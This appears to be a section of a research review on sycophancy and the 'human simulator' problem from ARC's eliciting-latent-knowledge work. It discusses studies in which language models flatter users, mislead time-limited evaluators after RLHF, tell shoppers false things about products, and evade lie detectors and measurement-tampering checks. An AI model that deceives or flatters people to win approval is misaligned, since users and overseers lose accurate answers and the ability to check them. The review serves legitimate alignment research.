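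Much of this probably comes from differences in the objections. Yao's user says only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while Yang's user gives reasons and cites sources. A base model that resists bare doubt may follow an argument, since it has learned to continue text plausibly. In Yao's experiments, the Llama 3.1 base model switched about half the time when the user's objection named another answer. The studies also scored replies differently. Yao and colleagues compared the probabilities of the option letters, while Yang and colleagues had another model judge free text, which is harder with base models because their replies are often incoherent.

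The two studies agree more about the training stages after the base model. In both, Tülu 3 gave way less after preference training than before it, while OLMo models gave way more with each stage (OLMo 2 in Yao's study, OLMo 3 in Yang's). Preference training can strengthen or weaken the tendency to give way, depending on the developer's recipe, but it doesn't create it in these families.

The other dispute is about what the preference data contain. Shapira and colleagues trace the growth of sycophancy to comparisons in which raters favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think this explanation is too broad, because raters' preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is deserved. But they did not train a model on the choices they examined, and optimisation can amplify a weak preference. Yang's results suggest that this amplification is usually slight in small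 open models. The GPT-4o update suggests that it can be much greater when a developer gives users' ratings extra weight, although OpenAI changed other things too.

### Imitation without a rater

If much sycophancy comes from imitating text, that sycophancy need not involve predicting a rater's judgment. A model learns to respond enthusiastically to users' plans if the example responses in supervised fine-tuning do so, and it can do this without estimating what the user believes or how a rater would score the reply. The human simulator, by contrast, depends by definition on estimating what a labeler would conclude.

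If a developer replaces careless raters with experts, a model that predicts its raters will adjust as training continues, because different answers now earn the reward. A model that has copied a habit may also adjust, but only if the new ratings happen to penalise the habit. A simpler remedy for that model is to remove the flattering examples, which Yang and colleagues recommend trying first. If this worked, it would be weak evidence about the human simulator, because ARC expects that one could arise even when every training answer is correct.

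Predicting a labeler's opinion also works on unfamiliar questions, where a habit may not. If a human simulator were asked about a kind of vault that no one has built, it would work out what a labeler would think of the footage, while an imitator would give whatever reply resembled its examples, whether or not that reply was agreeable. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes doesn't cover habits learned by imitation.

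Raters may still have shaped the examples. Yang and colleagues point out that frontier models wrote a sizeable portion of the fine-tuning data in these recipes, and those models had already gone through preference training. A small model could then learn flattery by imitating a larger one that had learned it by predicting raters' approval, without predicting approval itself. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace this influence because frontier developers don't publish their recipes in enough detail.

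The effect of Shapira and colleagues' proposed remedy also depends on the training stage at which sycophancy began. They derive the policy closest to the ordinary result of RLHF that is no more sycophantic than the model was before RLHF. This would prevent an increase like the one OpenAI described. It would not change SmolLM3's measured agreement with users' opinions, which was 91.8 per cent both before and after preference training.

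## Raters who lack the answer key

Replacing careless raters with experts helps only where the experts can recognise a true answer. Most questions in sycophancy experiments have answers that a rater knows or could look up, but ARC's worry is about questions whose true answers even experts cannot recognise.

### Who can answer the question

A crowd-worker rating answers knows that 18 − 12 is 6 and can look up the capital of Australia. On other questions, only the experimenters know the answer, because they hold a key the rater hasn't seen. Nobody knows the answer to some questions, such as whether a diamond is still there when the camera feed has been faked.

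GPQA is a good source of questions that only the experimenters can answer. Domain experts wrote its 448 four-option questions on biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the field got 34 per cent right, despite spending over half an hour on average with free use of the web. Experts in the field got 65 per cent. GPQA Diamond is the subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts answered wrongly.

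Whether someone can answer a question may change. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle first observed it through a telescope in September 1846. He found it about one degree from the calculated position. But more data doesn't always help a rater. Friedl and colleagues also describe a drone that streams its laser measurements to a person who can't interpret them. The person has all the same data but still can't tell what is in front of the drone.

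Questions of opinion have no answer key either, but for a different reason. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) tests sycophancy with 300 questions each from a survey of philosophers, a survey of language researchers and a political quiz. It counts a model as sycophantic whenever the model picks the answer that matches the user's stated view. The test can show that a model agrees with its users more often than chance, but not that it has given up a true answer.

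Factual tests mostly use questions that a rater could check. Sharma and colleagues used trivia and mathematics, and Vennemeyer and colleagues used sums, cities and the meanings of Spanish words. *FIGS* (2026) describes the benchmark SycEval as using mathematics problems and medical questions, with an AI grader that compares each answer with a reference answer. A crowd-worker in a hurry couldn't check some of the medical questions, but one with time and a search engine could.

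*Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) is a partial exception, because it tests models on GPQA Diamond as well as on school science questions. On the school questions, a misleading prompt cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B from 89.8 to 53.5 per cent, and that of the 32B version from 95.1 to 89.9 per cent. But the experiment varies only what the user suggests. To detect a human simulator, the experimenters would need not only hard questions but also the answers a rater would have given.

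### Three policies on an easy question and a hard one

Suppose a working chemist labels a model's training data. She knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but on one chemistry question she would choose B when the correct answer is A. This mistake is realistic, since GPQA's experts missed about a third of the questions in their own fields. The model has worked out that the answer is A.

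Two users with opposite opinions put each question to a direct translator, a simulator of the chemist, and a user-mirror, which repeats whatever answer the user has just given. The last two columns of the table show how many of each system's four answers the chemist marks as right and how many are right according to the answer key.

| Policy | Capital, user says Canberra | Capital, user says Sydney | Chemistry, user says A | Chemistry, user says B | Right by her marks | Right by the key |
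| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct translator | Canberra | Canberra | A | A | 2 | 4 |
| Simulator of the chemist | Canberra | Canberra | B | B | 4 | 2 |
| User-mirror | Canberra | Sydney | A | B | 2 | 2 |

On the capital question, the translator and the simulator give the same answer, and only the user-mirror gets it wrong. A developer who tests a fix for sycophancy on questions like this one will learn whether the model still follows its users, but not whether it follows its labeler.

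On the chemistry question, the simulator gives both users the same wrong answer, so it passes the opinion-flip test and the error shows only when its answer is checked against the key. The chemist marks the simulator highest and gives the direct translator and the user-mirror the same mark, so a developer who trained on those marks would reward the simulator. The simulator and the user-mirror get the same score against the key, so telling all three apart takes both the key and users who disagree.

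A real simulator would be harder to spot than the table suggests. If 95 of 100 test questions were easy, it would score about 95 and look like a capable model with a few gaps in its knowledge. Its errors would be more revealing than its score, because it would pick the chemist's wrong option every time, while a model that doesn't know the answer and picks at random among the three wrong options would pick it a third of the time. In practice the difference would be smaller, because an option that misleads the chemist may also mislead a model that doesn't know the answer.

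Harder questions also make the answer key less certain. When experts disagree with a question's writer, the writer may be wrong. GPQA Diamond reduces this risk by keeping only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly, but experimenters who use it have to simulate a less expert labeler.

### The neutral answer as a stand-in for belief

A wrong answer is evidence of simulation only if the model had the right answer available. Researchers usually judge this by the model's answer to a neutral prompt.

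In Vennemeyer and colleagues' version of this check, a model "knows" an answer if it passes two tests on the neutral prompt. It must assign the correct answer at least $e \approx 2.7$ times the probability of the next most likely answer, and produce the correct answer in at least 40 of 50 attempts. They call this an operational filter rather than a philosophical definition of knowledge. It works for sums and capital cities. But like the filters in the experiments on stated opinions, it would drop the revealing question, because a simulator of the chemist would give the wrong answer, B, in all 50 attempts.

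*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's answers to neutral questions to separate honesty from accuracy. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance by casting it as a spokesperson whose employer would prefer a different answer. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers conflict, the researchers record that the model has no belief. If they agree and the answer under pressure contradicts them, the researchers count that answer as a lie. They measure accuracy by whether the neutral answer is true.

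In early 2025, models lied on between 26.6 per cent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0 per cent (Grok 2) of examples. All of those models are now out of date, and the pattern across 27 models may matter more. Models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues also found that developers often present accuracy scores as evidence of honesty.

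The benchmark's definition of a lie doesn't mention the true answer, so in principle researchers could apply it to questions that nobody can answer, but this omission is also a weakness. Applying the benchmark's definitions to the chemistry example, with a user's opinion as the pressure, gives these results.

| Model | Neutral answer | Answer when the user says B | Honest? | Accurate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
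| Direct translator | A | A | Yes | Yes |
| User-mirror | A | B | No | Yes |
| Simulator of the chemist | B | B | Yes | No |
| Model that sincerely believes B | B | B | Yes | No |

The simulator gets the same result as a model that has made an honest mistake. Asking it more questions would help only if the chemist's beliefs are inconsistent, because the simulator's answers are as consistent as her beliefs.

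Even when the prompt leaves out the user's opinion, a model can repeat a common human belief. It can pick up the belief from pretraining on human text, as in Alexander's example of the broken mirror. Raters who share a mistaken belief also reward the model for stating it, whether or not the user has mentioned it.

Ren and colleagues recall that on TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they repeated popular misconceptions more often. The trend has since reversed with even larger models. This is encouraging, but it may show only that the models now repeat better-informed people. Plenty of text explains why popular misconceptions are wrong, so a model can score well by predicting what an expert would write. No such text exists for questions that no expert can answer.

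### Lies that change on review

A model's answers to neutral questions are also noisy. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of open models in 12 settings, including role-play, false claims of inability and agreement with mistaken users. They recorded each model's answer to a neutral question, applied pressure, and marked any later answer that contradicted the first as a candidate lie. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with the correct answers in view, about a quarter of the labels changed.

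Most of the changes involved sycophancy. In the setting Hopkins and colleagues call self-sycophancy, which concerns how a model treats its own earlier statements, 46 per cent of the labels were unstable. This is partly because models often answer differently when asked the same thing twice. If a user's wrong hint on 1,000 four-option questions causes 50 answers to switch to the user's option, and another 90 answers change at random, evenly among the other three options, about 30 of those 90 will also land on the user's option. A researcher who counts every switch towards the user would then label 80 answers sycophantic when only 50 are. Hopkins and colleagues add that people disagree about whether sycophantic answers are lies at all, and that GPT-5 often judged that they weren't.

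They had hoped to use the data to train a lie detector, which would be very useful for ELK if it worked on questions without a key. They scored detectors by the chance that a random lie gets a higher suspicion score than a random truthful answer, so guessing scores 0.5. Training raised the score from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but only to 0.70–0.75 on other kinds. Larger models did better without training. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 when simply prompted to judge whether an answer was a lie.

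Even a perfect score on this data would be little evidence that the detector could catch a human simulator. An answer is labeled a candidate lie only if it contradicts the neutral answer, and the simulator's answers never do. If a simulator had produced some of the examples, the detector would have learned to treat the simulator's errors as truthful.

### Evaluators with three minutes

Researchers don't have to rely on the neutral answer if they have an answer key that the evaluators lack. In the best-known experiment of this type, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave the evaluators too little time to be sure of the answers.

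In one task, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answers. In the other task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. The answer key was a set of tests, averaging 34 per problem, and a program had to pass all of them.

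Wen and colleagues hired 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students experienced in Python, who had ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, so they had no reason to reward flattery. They also weren't users with their own opinions for the model to copy. Evaluators approved an answer when they thought it more likely right than wrong, so approval and belief are the same thing in this experiment, as they are for ARC's labeler.

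The evaluators' verdicts came too late to train the models, so automatic rewards were used instead. For reading, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own. The evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with actual correctness (0.49). That gap is close to what Friedl and colleagues call a learnable mistake.

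The table shows how the models changed with reinforcement learning. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after, and gives the share of those wrong answers that evaluators accepted.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
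| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. For reading with the Chatbot Arena reward, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 points. In the second row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They had not become careless, since they spent slightly longer on each program after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

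Wen and colleagues also trained models using the answer key, rewarding only correct answers and programs. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and evaluators accepted far fewer additional wrong answers than under the original rewards. The harm therefore came from the mismatch between the reward and the truth. Using the answer key removed that mismatch, but this is possible only where someone has a key.

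Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts more problems of this kind. Raters who can't easily judge an answer's content, or are too tired to try, may rely on cues such as its length, and new biases may start to matter as rating gets harder.

### What the reading model could have known

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models for the reading task received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, not the passage, so they couldn't determine which answer was right. The model being trained received the passage cut to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that about 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna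 and colleagues re-ran the original training, the resulting models gave the same letter as their answer to about 98 per cent of the questions.

They then repeated the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward, using a newer Llama model that could take in the full passage. They also gave the passage to the reward model. Accuracy rose with the reward during training, from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

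The original team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They said cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

Their defence is reasonable for the reward model but not for the model in training. A judge who hasn't read the passage is a fair stand-in for a rater without the answer key. But ELK is about an AI that knows something its overseers don't, and a model that has seen a tenth of the passage usually has no such knowledge. The reading results show that training can make guesses more convincing, but not that a model is hiding what it knows.

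The programming results hold up better. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short there too, and that the limit on program length was tight. They suspect these problems explain part of the effect but would be surprised if they explained most of it. They didn't re-run that task or repeat the human evaluations, so nobody has measured whether evaluators are still fooled more often once the reading model can see its passage. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that training on users' feedback has done so in real products.

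### An assistant that knows the product

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the missing ingredient, a model that demonstrably has the information. It examines Llama models that an earlier study had trained with RLHF for users' immediate satisfaction. The models play a shopping assistant. The user asks for a particular feature but can see only the prices. The assistant also sees a table of product details, which shows that the cheapest item has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or omits that information. The experimenters wrote the table, so they know both what is true and what the assistant was told.

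Llama 3 8B told users that the cheapest item had the feature in these percentages of cases.

| What the assistant's table says | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The item has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also asked the models the question in multiple-choice form and used the probability of each option to estimate what the models believed. These estimates changed much less than what the models told users. The researchers conclude that the models had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. The estimate of belief is another answer to a question asked without pressure, but its limits matter less here because the feature was written in the prompt, so there was no human misconception to distort the estimate.

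In this task, more clearly than in the reading task, a model tells someone something false that it had the means to correct. But the task is less like the human simulator in another respect. A shopper who has seen only a price has no firm belief about the feature, so repeating her belief wouldn't produce a confident yes. She hopes the cheap item has it, and the models are better described as predicting what would satisfy her before the item arrives.

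If developers know what their raters can't see, they may be able to correct for it. In small proof-of-concept experiments, Lang and colleagues found that training improved when it included an explicit model of the rater's limited view. This would be easy in the shopping example, because the developers know the user sees only prices. Modeling the chemist's mistake about option B would be harder without already knowing that she was wrong.

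### Measurements with a hidden key

The SmartVault has cameras as well as a labeler, and *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2023) addresses the cameras' part of the problem. It introduces four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether something happened, but are sometimes wrong because of tampering. One dataset, modelled on the ELK report, consists of short Python programs, each with a vault that initially contains a diamond. Simulated robbers and protectors act on the vault, and three measurements then check for signs of the diamond.

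Each collection has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they sometimes don't. The trusted part corresponds to the questions that ARC's owners can answer confidently. A detector can learn from the text and the measurements, but the researchers withhold the true answers and use them only for scoring. The score is how often the detector ranks a case where the diamond is really there above one where the measurements wrongly indicate that it is.

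In the vault collection's training data, 40 per cent of the untrusted examples have a real diamond and three good readings, and 10 per cent have three good readings and no diamond. A detector that relied only on the readings would be right in 80 per cent of the cases with three good readings and would miss the theft in the other 20 per cent. It would also fit the trusted examples perfectly. Such a detector is like the evaluation simulator, except that it follows instruments instead of a person's judgment.

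Roger and colleagues found methods that beat simple baselines on most of the collections, but none reached the ceiling, which they estimated by training a model on the hidden true answers. On the vault programs, a model trained this way did the task easily, so the information needed to spot the missing diamond was available to it. The difficulty was extracting that information without the answer key.

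The researchers wrote the tampering into the data themselves, so the benchmarks test whether a method can find the truth behind bad measurements, not whether ordinary training would lead an AI to falsify them. Developers can use the benchmarks to compare detection methods on questions where only the experimenters have the answer. But using the best method on a real vault requires assuming that it works equally well where nobody has the answer, and no benchmark with an answer key can test that assumption.
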